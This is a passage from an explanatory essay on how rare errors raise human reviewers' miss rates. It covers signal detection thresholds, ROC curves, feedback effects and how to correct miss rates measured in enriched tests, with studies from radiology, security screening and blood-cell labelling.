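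Epping and colleagues therefore advise labelling companies to keep two sets of known items. The monitoring set should match the prevalence of the real work, while the feedback set can have whatever prevalence produces the best balance of errors. The hospital, likewise, should not estimate its natural miss rate from its training exercises. The two sets cannot be fully independent, because training with feedback also changes how people respond to the monitoring items. This effect is acceptable if training is a permanent part of the job, since the changed behaviour is then the natural behaviour. The measurement becomes misleading when the company tests its annotators during an intensive training period and applies the result to the months afterwards.

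The study also tested whether a company could correct the answers afterwards. Those who gave probabilities could be systematically too low or too high, so Epping and colleagues used the scored images to fit a correction,

ln(f/(1−f)) = α × ln(p/(1−p)) + β,

where p is the stated probability and f the corrected one. Applying this separately to each person made misses worse. With 20% blasts among the scored images, the individual miss rate rose to nearly 60%, while false alarms fell to about 3%. Epping and colleagues suggest that individual corrections are unstable because each person sees few scored images. Another likely reason is that accurate probabilities are often low when only one cell in five is a blast. An unsure annotator should then often answer below 50%, and the analysis counted only answers above 50% as flags.

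Correcting the group's averaged answers worked much better. When the researchers averaged the individually corrected answers of nine participants, the miss rate was still around 55%. Roughly three-quarters of the images with an average between about 29% and 43% were really blasts, so those averages were far too low. A second correction, fitted to the averages, cut the miss rate to about 9% and kept false alarms near 3%. The group's answers therefore contained most of the information needed to find the blasts, but before the second correction, the averages for many blasts fell below the 50% cut-off.

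Simply adding reviewers helps less. When 20% of the scored images were blasts and participants answered yes or no, a majority of nine missed 28% of blasts. If nine people each missed 37% and their errors were independent, the majority would miss only about 21%. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, individual students missed 51% of blasts at 10% prevalence, and majorities of seven missed even more. An organisation that has several people check each item should therefore run its sparse seeds through the whole procedure, including the vote, instead of calculating the group's miss rate from one reviewer's.

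The misses also carried over to image-recognition networks that Epping and colleagues trained on the labels. Networks trained on the yes-or-no majority labels from the 20% condition missed 24% of blasts in new images, not much better than the 28% missed in the labels themselves.

A prevalence of 20% is far from rare, and the scored images may have been unusually influential because they provided most of the participants' incentive. At a prevalence of 0.3%, even a small set of balanced feedback items would supply most of the errors that reviewers saw. If the hospital gave feedback on one extra draft in every hundred, and half of those extra drafts contained an error, reviewers would see about five planted errors for every three natural ones.

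## Whether rarity changes only the threshold

The model-based correction assumes that reviewers who rarely see an error can tell flawed drafts from sound ones as well as they did in the enriched test. If rarity also makes them worse at this, their ROC curve is lower, and the hospital's reviewers miss more than the 30% that the correction predicts.

Wolfe describes the effect of rarity as "largely, but not entirely" a threshold shift. Researchers who track eye movements or study key presses have found that rarity also changes how thoroughly people look and how hastily they answer. Neither is a change of threshold in the theory's sense.

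### The pooled experiments

The best evidence for a pure threshold shift is the 2026 meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, which includes 62 comparisons between low and medium (40–60%) prevalence. The effect size is Hedges' g, which is the medium-prevalence average minus the low-prevalence average, divided by the standard deviation across observers, with a small adjustment for sample size. A positive g for discriminability therefore means that observers did worse when targets were rare.

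| | Average g | 95% interval for the average | 95% prediction interval for a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | −1.80 | −2.142 to −1.457 | −3.498 to −0.102 |
| Discriminability (d') | 0.131 | −0.108 to 0.371 | −0.659 to 0.922 |

The threshold moved a long way, but the average change in d' was small and not statistically significant. If a single assumption had to cover every search task, a constant d' would be a good one.

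The threshold figure may be somewhat inflated, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the experiments are a more likely explanation. They found no such pattern for discriminability (d'). However, they could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects they identified, because the publications reported too little data on the rest, and it is unknown whether d' changed in those.

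### Why a small average does not settle it for one task

The hospital needs to know how d' changes in its own task, so the prediction interval matters more than the interval for the average. The prediction interval is wide because the true effect seems to vary between tasks, with a standard deviation of about 0.39. Caruso and colleagues attribute this variation to features of the tasks rather than to prevalence alone. They may be right, but their explanation doesn't help the hospital much, because it cannot tell which of the tasks its doctors' reading most resembles. All 62 comparisons come from visual search, with targets such as letters, tools, weapons and tumours.

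The hospital also can't subtract 0.131 from its reviewers' d', because g is in different units. In *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, 97 students looked for tools among other objects. When nobody was filming them, their d' averaged 3.63 at 50% prevalence and 3.45 at 2%, while c rose from 0.19 to 1.24. The published standard errors imply standard deviations across students of about 0.64 for d' and 0.25 for c. The fall of 0.18 in d' is therefore a g of about 0.3 in magnitude, and the rise of 1.05 in c is a g of about 4. A g of 1 is more than twice as large a change in d' as in c.

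With the same spread across people, the average g of 0.131 would correspond to a fall of only 0.08 in d', with a prediction interval from a rise of 0.42 to a fall of 0.59. If people differed half as much, these changes in d' would be half as large.

A constant d' may not mean constant discriminability. Suppose the ROC slope for drafts is 0.6, close to what Sterchi and colleagues found for baggage. If the hospital's reviewers only raised their threshold, they would miss 18% of errors at their natural false-alarm rate of 0.76%, and their d' would appear to rise from 2.95 to 3.33. If their d' stayed at 2.95, they would miss 30%, and d_a, the better measure here, would fall from 2.86 to 2.40. So if many of the tasks in the meta-analysis had slopes below 1, a flat average d' could hide a real loss of discriminability.

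Observers who raise no false alarms cause a further problem, since their d' would be infinite. When Caruso and colleagues worked from raw accuracy data, they replaced a false-alarm rate of zero with 1/(2N), where N is the number of sound items. An observer in Miyazaki's videotaping experiment saw 50 sound displays at 50% prevalence and 490 at 2%. Under this rule, someone with no false alarms in either condition would get a rate of 1% at 50% prevalence and 0.1% at 2%. That difference alone adds 0.76 to d' at low prevalence, even though the observer hasn't changed. (The matching rule for perfect hit rates lowers d' at low prevalence, but few observers catch every target.) Miyazaki's students averaged less than one false alarm each at 2% prevalence, so their real loss of discriminability may well have been larger than 0.18.

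### A stable AUC in radiology

Radiology researchers often measure discriminability with AUC instead. In a 2003 paper, Gur and colleagues had 14 readers look for lung nodules, interstitial disease and collapsed lungs at five levels of prevalence, and detected no effect of prevalence on AUC. AUC was also stable in VIPER. In *You shall not pass*, a study of people checking faces to spot fake IDs, prevalence moved the threshold and had a much smaller effect on discriminability.

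Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007), in *The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, reanalyzed the confidence ratings from the 2003 data. As an abnormality became rarer, readers gave higher average ratings of confidence that it was present, and the increase was very similar for cases with and without the abnormality. AUC depends only on how often a case with the abnormality gets a higher rating than a case without it, so it stays about the same when ratings rise by similar amounts in both groups.

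Surprisingly, if these readers had reported every case above a fixed rating, they would have caught more disease at low prevalence. They might also have moved their cut-off for reporting a case, which cannot be determined from average ratings. AUC would have looked just as stable if the ratings had moved in the opposite direction and misses had risen.

A stable AUC seems to remove the need to estimate a miss rate. An organisation could run an enriched test and report the AUC, which should also hold at natural prevalence. Yuan, Su and Zhu (2015), in *Threshold-Free Measures for Assessing the Performance of Medical Screening Tests*, note that medical researchers frequently use AUC, which depends on neither the threshold nor the prevalence of the disease. This is an advantage when comparing two imaging devices, because the better device should not lose just because its readers were more cautious.

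But the hospital wants to know how many errors reach patients, and AUC doesn't measure that. The hospital's reviewers have an AUC of 0.98 both when they miss 7% of errors and when they have raised their threshold and miss 30%. AUC averages over all the thresholds a reviewer might use, but only the one the reviewer actually uses affects patients.

The two kinds of measure can also disagree in practice. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, a study of readers of colon CT scans, reached very different conclusions when it compared AUC than when it compared hit and false-alarm rates. The confidence scores were so unevenly distributed that each reader's ROC curve summarised data from only 15% to 47% of the 107 patients. The study favoured hit and false-alarm rates because they reflect the decisions that guide treatment.

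People may work differently when targets are rare even if AUC is stable. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, researchers told radiologists before each viewing how many abnormal images to expect. ROC analysis found no significant effect of these expectations, but when radiologists expected fewer abnormalities, they spent less time on each image and looked at fewer places in it.

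### Stopping early and looking in the wrong place

Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019) review eye-tracking research in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects before giving up, take longer to reach the target, and are more likely to look straight at a target without reporting it. A higher threshold for judging objects could explain why people don't report targets they have looked at, but it cannot explain why they fail to look at objects in the first place.

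Such failures are common outside the laboratory. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking research in which radiologists never looked at the area around the cancer in more than a third of their misses. Not all of those misses are due to rarity.

Rarity may also affect where people look first. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to find a T among Ls. In the control block, 10% of displays contained a T. The other block added 50 trials with feedback to ordinary trials like these, and half or all of the added trials contained a T. Students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials of that block, with no detectable change in false alarms, so Becker and colleagues concluded that discriminability had improved. In a later experiment with an eye tracker, the extra trials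 drew people's eyes towards items that shared features with the targets they had been seeing often, but did not make them inspect more items or change their threshold.

That conclusion about discriminability is less secure than it looks, because students raised false alarms on only about 1% of displays. On a curve with a slope of 1, a lower threshold that raised the hit rate from 70% to 80% would have raised false alarms from 1% to only about 2%. The eye tracking is stronger evidence. Something similar could easily happen with drafts. A doctor will probably check the dose first after recently catching several wrong ones, but may skim past it after months without seeing one.

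### Hasty key presses

Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), proposed that many misses are mistaken key presses. Someone who has pressed "absent" hundreds of times in a row may press it again just before realising the target is there. Twenty young adults looked for tools at prevalences of 50%, 10% and 2%. Half of them could press a key during the next trial to reverse their last answer.

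| Prevalence | Misses, no correction possible | Misses before corrections | Misses after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

The first column of misses comes from one group of ten, and the other two columns come from the second group. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence does not affect the error rate when people can correct themselves. They even suggested that experimenters might safely plant extra targets in studies of rare-target search. If so, enriched tests would be much less of a problem.

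The data do not quite support that. Even after corrections, misses rose from 4% to 10%. The rise was not statistically significant, but that means little with only ten people. Slips towards "absent" also do not easily explain the false alarms. In the group without corrections, hits fell by about a quarter between 50% and 2% prevalence. If people had simply pressed "absent" by reflex on a quarter of trials, false alarms would have fallen by a quarter too. They fell from 0.70% to 0.06%, which suggests people had also become more demanding, although these rates rest on fewer than ten false alarms each.

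Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* reports that, in the later work, a chance to correct the last answer made only a marginal difference when the task was hard. This makes sense, since people can correct only what they have noticed.

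Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty key presses explain misses in radiology, where readers typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Participants in their experiment averaged under three seconds. Reviewers of drafts probably work at a pace closer to the radiologists', unless they have started approving drafts almost unread. An undo button would help catch hasty key presses, and a count of its uses would show how often reviewers notice them.

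### What each mechanism does to the ROC curve

When a higher threshold moves the hospital's reviewers down along the same curve, hits fall by a quarter but false alarms by almost nine-tenths.

Reflexive approvals reduce both rates by the same proportion. If reviewers pass a quarter of drafts without a real decision, hits fall from 93% to 70% and false alarms from 7% to 5.3%. The result is nearly the same if they stop reading before reaching a quarter of the errors, provided that whatever triggers false alarms is spread through the drafts in the same way. In both cases, d' drops from 2.95 to about 2.1, which puts the reviewers on a lower ROC curve. They can't recover the lost hits by flagging more readily, except by flagging drafts at random.

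Poorer guidance, in which reviewers look in less useful places, can be worse still, because it reduces hits and may leave false alarms unchanged.

These differences can make the flag-rate correction badly wrong. When false alarms fall only from 7% to 5.3%, the correction implies that the threshold has hardly moved and gives a miss rate of 9%, but the true rate is 30%. So a stable flag rate does not prove that an organisation's reviewers are as careful at work as they were in the test.

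### Two biases that look like one threshold

Even a shift that looks like a pure change of threshold can have more than one cause. *Disentangling prevalence induced biases in medical image decision-making* (2021), by Trueblood and colleagues, separated two of them. Participants looked for blasts among white blood cells, as in the labelling study by Epping and colleagues. Trueblood (2022), in *Behavioral Science Contributions to Medical Image Decision-making*, sets out the three experiments:

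- 39 students worked at 25%, 50% and 75% prevalence.
- 57 other students began at 50% and then moved to either 10% or 90%.
- 19 medical laboratory professionals began at 50% and then moved to 90%.

The researchers used a diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence over time until the running total reaches one of two boundaries, "blast" or "not a blast". Prevalence can enter this process in two places. It can move the starting point closer to the more common answer before the person has seen anything, which is a response bias. Or it can change how the person interprets the image, so that the same cell looks more or less like a blast. To measure the second bias, the researchers had a neural network estimate the log-odds, o, that each image showed a blast, and modelled the average speed at which evidence builds up as

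drift = u + v × o.

Here v is the weight a person gives to the image's features, and u is a bias that can vary with prevalence.

Students mainly showed the first bias and professionals the second. Signal detection theory cannot tell the two biases apart. In *Prevalence induced Biases in Medical Image Decision-making*, Trueblood (2021) simulated people with each bias, and the standard analysis showed both as a change in threshold. The same analysis of the experimental data also showed a shift in threshold but no change in discriminability.

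This undermines the common inference that rarity does not affect perception if only the threshold moves. It matters less for the correction. The bias u is the same for blasts and normal cells, so it shifts the evidence for both in the same direction and leaves the ROC curve roughly unchanged. The hospital could still find the new point on the curve from the flag rate, whichever bias its reviewers had.

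The distinction matters more for predicting how the threshold will change. In the model, a head start for one answer matters less as evidence builds up, but a bias in interpreting the evidence keeps adding to the total. Asking reviewers to take longer might therefore help novices more than experts. But Trueblood didn't test professionals at low prevalence, so we can only guess at their bias when targets are rare.

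### What a small loss of discriminability costs

Suppose the hospital knows from its flags that the natural false-alarm rate is 0.76%, and that the ROC slope is 1. The hit rate then follows from

z(H) = d' + z(F) = 2.95 − 2.43 = 0.52,

which gives the familiar 30% of misses. If rarity has lowered d', the whole loss comes out of z(H), because the false-alarm rate is already fixed.

| Fall in d' when errors are rare | AUC | Corrected estimate | True miss rate | Residual bias |
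|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 30% | 37% | −7 points |
| 0.4 | 0.96 | 30% | 45% | −15 points |

When reviewers are good, a nearly stable AUC doesn't mean the correction is accurate. The drop from 0.98 to 0.96 in the AUC column would be hard to detect in most reader studies, but with that drop reviewers miss 50% more errors than the correction predicts.

Falls of this size are quite plausible. If the spread in d' among Miyazaki's students is typical and the true effects in the meta-analysis follow a normal distribution, d' would fall by 0.2 or more in about a third of tasks and by 0.4 or more in about one in ten. In about one in seven it would rise by at least 0.2, making the correction 7 or more points too high. These rough figures mostly describe prevalences of 2% to 5%. At 0.3% d' could fall further, although among Miyazaki's students it fell only between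 50% and 10% prevalence and not between 10% and 2%.

The correction seems well worth making. If d' falls by 0.2, the uncorrected estimate of 7% would be 30 points too low, while the corrected one would be 7 points too low. The unknown ROC slope is a bigger problem than that fall, because it could put the corrected rate anywhere from 16% to 48%. The correction is most dangerous when reviewers work quite differently in the test and on the job. The hospital can check for that by logging how long doctors spend on the drafts they pass and how often they open the patient's record. If either drops sharply in ordinary work, the hospital should treat the corrected miss rate as a minimum and plant flaws sparsely to find out how much higher the real rate is.

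## Whether feedback changes the size or direction of the effect

A doctor who passes a flawed draft usually hears nothing more about it. In many experiments on rare targets, observers learn after every image whether they were right, which is one way they can discover that targets are rare. If the hospital takes the size of the threshold shift from such experiments, or gives feedback in its own tests, the corrected miss rate may be too high for doctors who work without feedback. The correction could even have the wrong sign, because in some experiments without feedback people flagged more items as targets became rarer.

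### People who flag more when targets are rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) named this opposite pattern in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. They showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students for whom the share stayed at 50% did not change their judgments. The effect also appeared when the experimenters warned students that blue dots would become less common, and when they offered $10 to the five most consistent students.

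In another of their experiments, which is closer to checking text, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. For half the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from 33% to 4%, and these students then rejected more of the ambiguous proposals. A doctor who has not seen a wrong dose for weeks might similarly start to flag drafts for vague wording.

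In signal-detection terms, this looks like a lower threshold, which would mean fewer misses and more false alarms. Levari and colleagues did not calculate either rate because they thought there was no objectively correct answer to whether a dot is blue or a proposal is acceptable. The change was also mostly in the middle of the range, so it may matter little for errors that any doctor would recognise.

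### The same task with and without feedback

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found opposite effects with and without feedback, using the same dots. Their analysis covered 51 people, who each judged 600 dots with feedback and 600 without. In both conditions, the share of blue dots dropped unannounced from 50% to 10% after 200 trials. With feedback, people called fewer dots blue after the drop, including some of the bluest. Without it, they called more dots blue. Discriminability stayed about the same.

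Lyu and colleagues propose that feedback changes the effect because it changes what people monitor. Without feedback, people notice only that they are answering "blue" less often, and may conclude that they have become too strict. People who get feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, because most dots are not blue, and become stricter to avoid them.

A second experiment, with 48 people and shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, gave a similar result, except that people who had feedback first did not flag more after the feedback stopped. They seemed to keep the strict threshold they had just learned.

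It's less clear that the reversal occurs in professional tasks. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, tested 25 novices and 21 people who review blood smears professionally. Each judged 360 cells with feedback and 360 without, and the share of blasts fell from 50% to 20% after the first 120. Nobody told them the prevalence. The published regression implies these average thresholds:

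| | c at 50% | c at 20% | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, feedback | −0.04 | 0.55 | +0.59 |
| Novices, no feedback | 0.45 | 0.39 | −0.06 |
| Experts, feedback | 0.01 | 0.27 | +0.26 |
| Experts, no feedback | 0.48 | 0.43 | −0.05 |

Without feedback, the thresholds moved slightly in the direction of concept change, but not significantly. With feedback, experts' thresholds moved less than half as far as novices' did.

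The high starting thresholds without feedback have two sources. About half of each group had done the feedback part first and carried over a strict threshold. Novices who started without feedback had a threshold of only 0.04, but the nine experts who did so were already at 0.37, although half the cells they saw were blasts. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the experts brought an expectation of rare blasts from their jobs. If the hospital's doctors do the same, an enriched test without feedback already captures part of their working threshold, and a correction for the whole drop in prevalence from 50% to 0.3% would count that part twice.

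Other tasks mostly give the same picture, in which taking away feedback shrinks the usual effect or removes it but seldom clearly reverses it:

- In Wolfe's large experiment on melanomas and moles, the threshold was clearly higher at 20% prevalence than at 50% when people got feedback. Without feedback it was 0.31 at 20% and 0.34 at 50%, a difference that could easily be chance.
- Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people search for a T among Ls at 80% and 20% prevalence. The 106 participants with feedback missed more Ts at 20% and gave up sooner on displays without one. The 98 without feedback showed no reliable change in misses or search time, but they raised more false alarms at 20%.
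- In the fake-ID study, *You shall not pass*, students compared faces with ID photos when 10%, 50% or 90% of the pairs were mismatches. Prevalence affected accuracy when they got feedback, even if only after errors, but had no significant effect without it. When the photos were at least a year apart, a smaller threshold shift did remain without feedback.

The fake-ID result is weak evidence that the effect disappears, since each combination of prevalence and feedback had only about nine students.

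### A correction that makes the estimate worse

A study of road hazards can show how inaccurate a correction may be when it comes from the wrong feedback condition. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022), drivers watched dashboard-camera clips a third of a second long and reported whether each contained a hazard. Each version of the experiment used a different group of 16 drivers.

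| Feedback | Misses at 50% | Misses at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| After every clip | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| Only after a missed hazard | 16.1% | 25.6% |
| None after individual clips | 23.6% | 26.6% |

Suppose an analyst had only the 50% result from the group without feedback, and took the effect of rarity from the group with full feedback. In that group, z(H) fell by 0.65. Subtracting this from z(0.764), which is 0.72, leaves 0.07, so the predicted miss rate at 4% is 47%. The observed rate was 27%. The corrected estimate is 20 points too high, while the uncorrected 24% is only 3 points too low. (Kosovicheva and colleagues do not make this calculation, which uses their group averages.)

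The group without feedback did get some information. The experimenters told everyone in the 4% condition that hazards would be relatively rare, and all groups saw their overall percentage of correct answers every 60 trials. But misses barely affect that percentage at 4% prevalence, because someone who misses a quarter of the hazards loses only one percentage point of accuracy.

### The pooled estimate

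In the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, the threshold shifted more in experiments that gave feedback after every trial than in experiments that gave none (b = −0.969 in units of Hedges' g, 95% interval −1.86 to −0.081). The minus sign means that when targets were rare, observers with feedback became stricter by a wider margin than observers without it.

For the hospital, the coefficient is easier to use as a ratio. The pooled shift was −1.80, and the published counts imply that 22 of the 62 comparisons had trial-by-trial feedback, 34 had none and 6 had feedback per block. If every comparison counted equally, the average shift would be about −2.4 with feedback and −1.5 without, so observers without feedback would shift about 60% as far. Given the interval for b, this ratio could be anywhere from about 40% to 95%. The ratio compares different experiments, which may also have differed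 in other ways.

The pooled search experiments show a substantial shift without feedback, while the direct comparisons above found little or none. This may be because people in many search tasks can tell when they have found a target. Someone who sees a gun in a bag knows it without being told, and can work out that guns are rare. Cox's letter search fits this explanation badly, though, because a T is very easy to recognize. His lower prevalence of 20% may have been too high for people to notice that targets were scarce.

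Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect for jobs without it. They found no significant difference between studies with and without feedback in how the threshold depended on the exact prevalence level. But the interval for that difference (−0.136 to 0.116 per percentage point) is several times as wide as the pooled effect of prevalence, so a slope measured with feedback could still be wrong for work without it.

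Feedback given per block is closer to a monthly score sheet, but there is little evidence on it. The estimated difference from no feedback was 0.140 (−0.266 to 0.546), based on six comparisons, all from one publication.

### False feedback

Summary feedback can shift the threshold considerably if it mentions misses. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, 60 people without medical training looked for cancers in 500 mammograms at 4% prevalence. After each block, one group of 20 read that most people missed 20% of cancers and that they were missing around 40%, whatever their real score. This group then missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms than a control group without feedback, with no significant change in d'. Another group read that they were missing about 16%, slightly better than average, and behaved like the controls.

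A further experiment gave false feedback about both misses and false alarms to try to reduce both. Misses did not fall, and false alarms rose.

The same paper describes an earlier letter-search experiment by Schwark and colleagues, who falsely told observers that they had missed a target on 20% of the displays that had none. Those observers also missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms. One would expect this if people use feedback partly to judge how common targets are, since each reported miss adds a target to their count.

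True scores could have a similar effect. If the hospital tells its doctors how many errors they missed on an enriched test, that feedback may change the miss rate it measures next.

### The prevalence reviewers think they face

Reviewers can respond only to the prevalence they believe in. If p̂ is a reviewer's own estimate, the ideal rule becomes

ln β = ln((1−p̂)/p̂) + payoff term,

and the actual prevalence, p, matters only through its influence on p̂. With feedback after every item, p̂ should approach p fairly quickly. Without it, p̂ depends on what people have heard, what they remember from earlier work and how often they find themselves flagging something.

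Reviewers' own flags are a poor guide to prevalence. If the hospital's reviewers kept the threshold from the enriched test, they would flag about 7% of ordinary drafts, nearly all of them sound. A reviewer who trusted those flags would overestimate prevalence more than twentyfold. That estimate is still well below 50%, so the reviewer would become stricter, flag fewer drafts, and then think errors were even rarer. For a reviewer who follows the ideal rule with equal payoffs, this loop ends at a miss rate of almost 90%, compared with 69% for one who knows the true prevalence. Alternatively, the reviewer might take the small number of flags as a sign of carelessness and start flagging more, as the people judging dots apparently did.

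In *Great expectations*, Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff (2021) warn of such self-fulfilling expectations in jobs without immediate feedback. They gave two groups the same search task without feedback and changed only the opening instructions. They told one group that each display contained "one or two" targets and the other that it contained "up to two". Every display had at least one, but Wolfe recounts that people who heard "up to two" made more errors because they sometimes concluded that a display had no target.

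Stated prevalence can have the same kind of influence. Trueblood's earlier blast-cell experiments gave no trial-by-trial feedback but told people the prevalence at the start of each block, and their thresholds shifted in the usual direction. In the 2025 study, without either feedback or a stated prevalence, thresholds hardly moved. Stated prevalence also affects how long radiologists look. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* summarises two studies in which radiologists spent 8 to 10 seconds on a normal chest X-ray when told that 9 of 30 were abnormal, and 17 to 18 seconds when told that 22 were. The real number was always 15.

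But people do not always act on what they are told about prevalence. The drivers without feedback knew that hazards would be rare but missed hardly more of them, and the novices searching luggage relied more on experience than on instructions. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* calls the findings on explicit prevalence information inconclusive. Plausibly, a definite number influences people more than a vague warning, and either influences them less when they can learn the prevalence for themselves.

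Knowing about the effect does not seem to protect people from it. Kosovicheva and colleagues told 16 drivers that people often miss rare events and asked them to look out for the rare hazards, while another 16 got no such briefing. Across both groups, misses rose from 37% at 10% prevalence to 57% at 1%, and the briefing made no significant difference. (Each driver saw only five hazards at 1%, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.)

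Reviewers' beliefs about a test therefore matter as much as its contents. A doctor who knows that an afternoon session is an error-detection test will expect errors, even if the hospital plants only a few. The radiologists in the clinic studied by Evans and colleagues apparently took the planted cases for ordinary work, so they presumably expected no more errors than usual. Their misses still rose, even though a clinic cannot tell radiologists after each case whether they were right. For experienced professionals who know that flaws are rare, this result is better evidence than the near-zero shifts among uninformed volunteers.

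### What this means for each correction

The table shows what happens if the hospital corrects its miss rate from 7% to 30% using a threshold shift measured with feedback, but its doctors shift less at work. The 60% comes from the pooled experiments. Novices in the blast-cell study showed the reversed shift of −0.13 when they started without feedback.

| Threshold shift at work | True miss rate | Bias without correction | Bias with correction |
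|---|---|---|---|
| Same as with feedback (0.95) | 30% | −23 points | 0 |
| 60% as large (0.57) | 18% | −11 | +12 |
| None | 7% | 0 | +23 |
| Slightly reversed (−0.13) | 5% | +2 | +25 |

Counting flags avoids much of this problem. If the doctors' threshold has not moved, they will flag about 7% of ordinary drafts, and the flag-rate correction will leave the miss rate at 7%. If they have started counting more things as errors, they will flag more than 7%, and the correction will lower the estimate. Calculating the threshold from theory lacks this safeguard, so if the hospital does that, it should at least ask doctors how common they think errors are, both in the test and at work, and use those answers in place of the true prevalences.

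When a hospital tests doctors at several prevalence levels, it should give them the same feedback they get at work. This is harder than just switching the messages off. At work, doctors have had months to form an impression of how common errors are, but in a short block at 2% prevalence with no feedback, they may never realise that errors have become rare. Their miss rates would then barely change between levels, and the extended line would be too flat.

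Ordinary feedback also tends to reveal false alarms more than misses. Wolfe points out that airport screeners may learn whether a suspect bag was dangerous because someone opens it, while a missed weapon probably generates no feedback. Doctors who flag a sound draft may hear that it was fine, but a missed error looks to them like a correct pass. This probably raises their threshold for flagging, because the only mistakes they hear about are false alarms. The drivers who heard only about their misses had the opposite kind of partial feedback, and their miss rate rose by less than half as much as with full feedback. Lyu and colleagues noted in 2021 that the effects of delayed and incomplete feedback were unknown, so the hospital would do best to give the same feedback in the test as in ordinary work, including who hears about which mistakes and how soon.

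If a team cannot copy the feedback conditions of the real work, it can estimate the shift both with and without feedback and report both results. It should use separate groups of reviewers, because people who get feedback first keep the threshold they learned. In the example, the hospital might report a natural miss rate of 18% without feedback and 30% with it, and say which is closer to how its doctors work.

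If the hospital plants sparse seeds in ordinary work and does not reveal them, doctors get the feedback they normally would. In the combined design, δ absorbs a constant difference in feedback, as it does a constant drift. But if the hospital starts sending doctors a monthly report of their missed errors, it has to measure δ again.

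## How much of the gap between test and work is due to prevalence

Feedback is only one way a test differs from ordinary work. The hospital's planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and reviewers may not have the patient's record during the test. Correcting for prevalence does not remove these differences. If reviewers miss 7% of errors in the test and 30% at work, rarity may explain only part of the 23-point gap. The effect of rarity may also be larger than 23 points, if another difference made the test harder and narrowed the gap.

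### Radiologists who did better at work

*The "laboratory" effect* (Gur and colleagues, 2008) compared nine experienced radiologists' readings of the same screening mammograms in the clinic and in a laboratory. The laboratory set mixed mammograms that each radiologist had read in the clinic with others that none of them had read there. Each radiologist read about 300 cases, and about 25% of the women had cancer, according to *Systematic review* (Boone, Halligan and colleagues, 2011). The radiologists knew that cancer was more common in the set than in the clinic, but not by how much.

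They did significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory (P = 0.035), with a higher average hit rate and a lower average false-alarm rate. If prevalence had been the only difference, they should have caught more cancers and raised more false alarms in the laboratory. They also differed less from one another in the clinic (P < 0.01).

A change of threshold cannot produce this result, because it moves hits and false alarms in the same direction. The radiologists must have been worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue in the laboratory. They may also have lowered their thresholds there, but any hits they gained that way were fewer than the hits they lost to whatever made their readings worse. A prevalence correction would have made the estimate worse, because the laboratory hit rate was already too low and the correction would have lowered it further.

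Boone and colleagues describe an earlier mammography study by Rutter and Taplin in which 27 radiologists also had higher hit rates and fewer false alarms in practice than in a test. They suggest that radiologists may do worse in tests because they know the readings have no consequences for patients, often do them at unsocial hours, and may have less clinical information.

Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found signs of the opposite. Ten expert readers in Australia each reread 200 cases from their own clinical work, and their median hit rates were higher in the test than in the clinic, though not significantly. Soh and colleagues point out that Gur's radiologists had computer-aided detection only in the clinic, and that Rutter and Taplin's had extra images there. They tried to give their own readers the same information both times. Taking the test in a laboratory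 instead of at their usual workstation made little difference, but readers' agreement with the clinical decisions was lowest when they couldn't see the woman's earlier mammograms.

But the way Soh and colleagues chose the cases could explain the higher hit rates. They aimed to give each reader ten cancers that the reader had caught in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed, which fixes the clinical hit rate at 50%. Suppose half of all cancers are obvious and half are subtle, and a reader catches all the obvious ones and 60% of the subtle ones, for a true hit rate of 80%. Of the ten caught cancers in the test, about six would be obvious and four subtle, while all ten missed ones would be subtle. On a second reading, the reader would catch about 14 or 15 of the 20, so the hit rate would appear to rise from 50% to over 70% even though the reader had not changed.

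An organisation that builds a test from its own reviewers' past hits and misses would have the same problem. It has to include the hits and misses in their natural proportions or reweight the results.

### A Swedish comparison

A comparison in Sweden avoided this problem. Researchers took 758 screening mammograms from the Karolinska University Hospital, half of them from women who received a cancer diagnosis within two years. They chose women at random within each group, regardless of what the original radiologists had decided. The original decisions therefore give a fair estimate of the hit rate and false-alarm rate in ordinary screening, even though half the women in the sample had cancer.

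Three breast radiologists then reread the mammograms, first without AI and at least six weeks later with it. As in the original screening, two radiologists read each case and a discussion settled whether to recall the woman. Nobody told them how many of the women had cancer.

| | Original screening | Enriched reading, no AI | Enriched reading with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 39% | 19% | 25% |
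| False-alarm rate | 2% | 33% | 14% |
| d' | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

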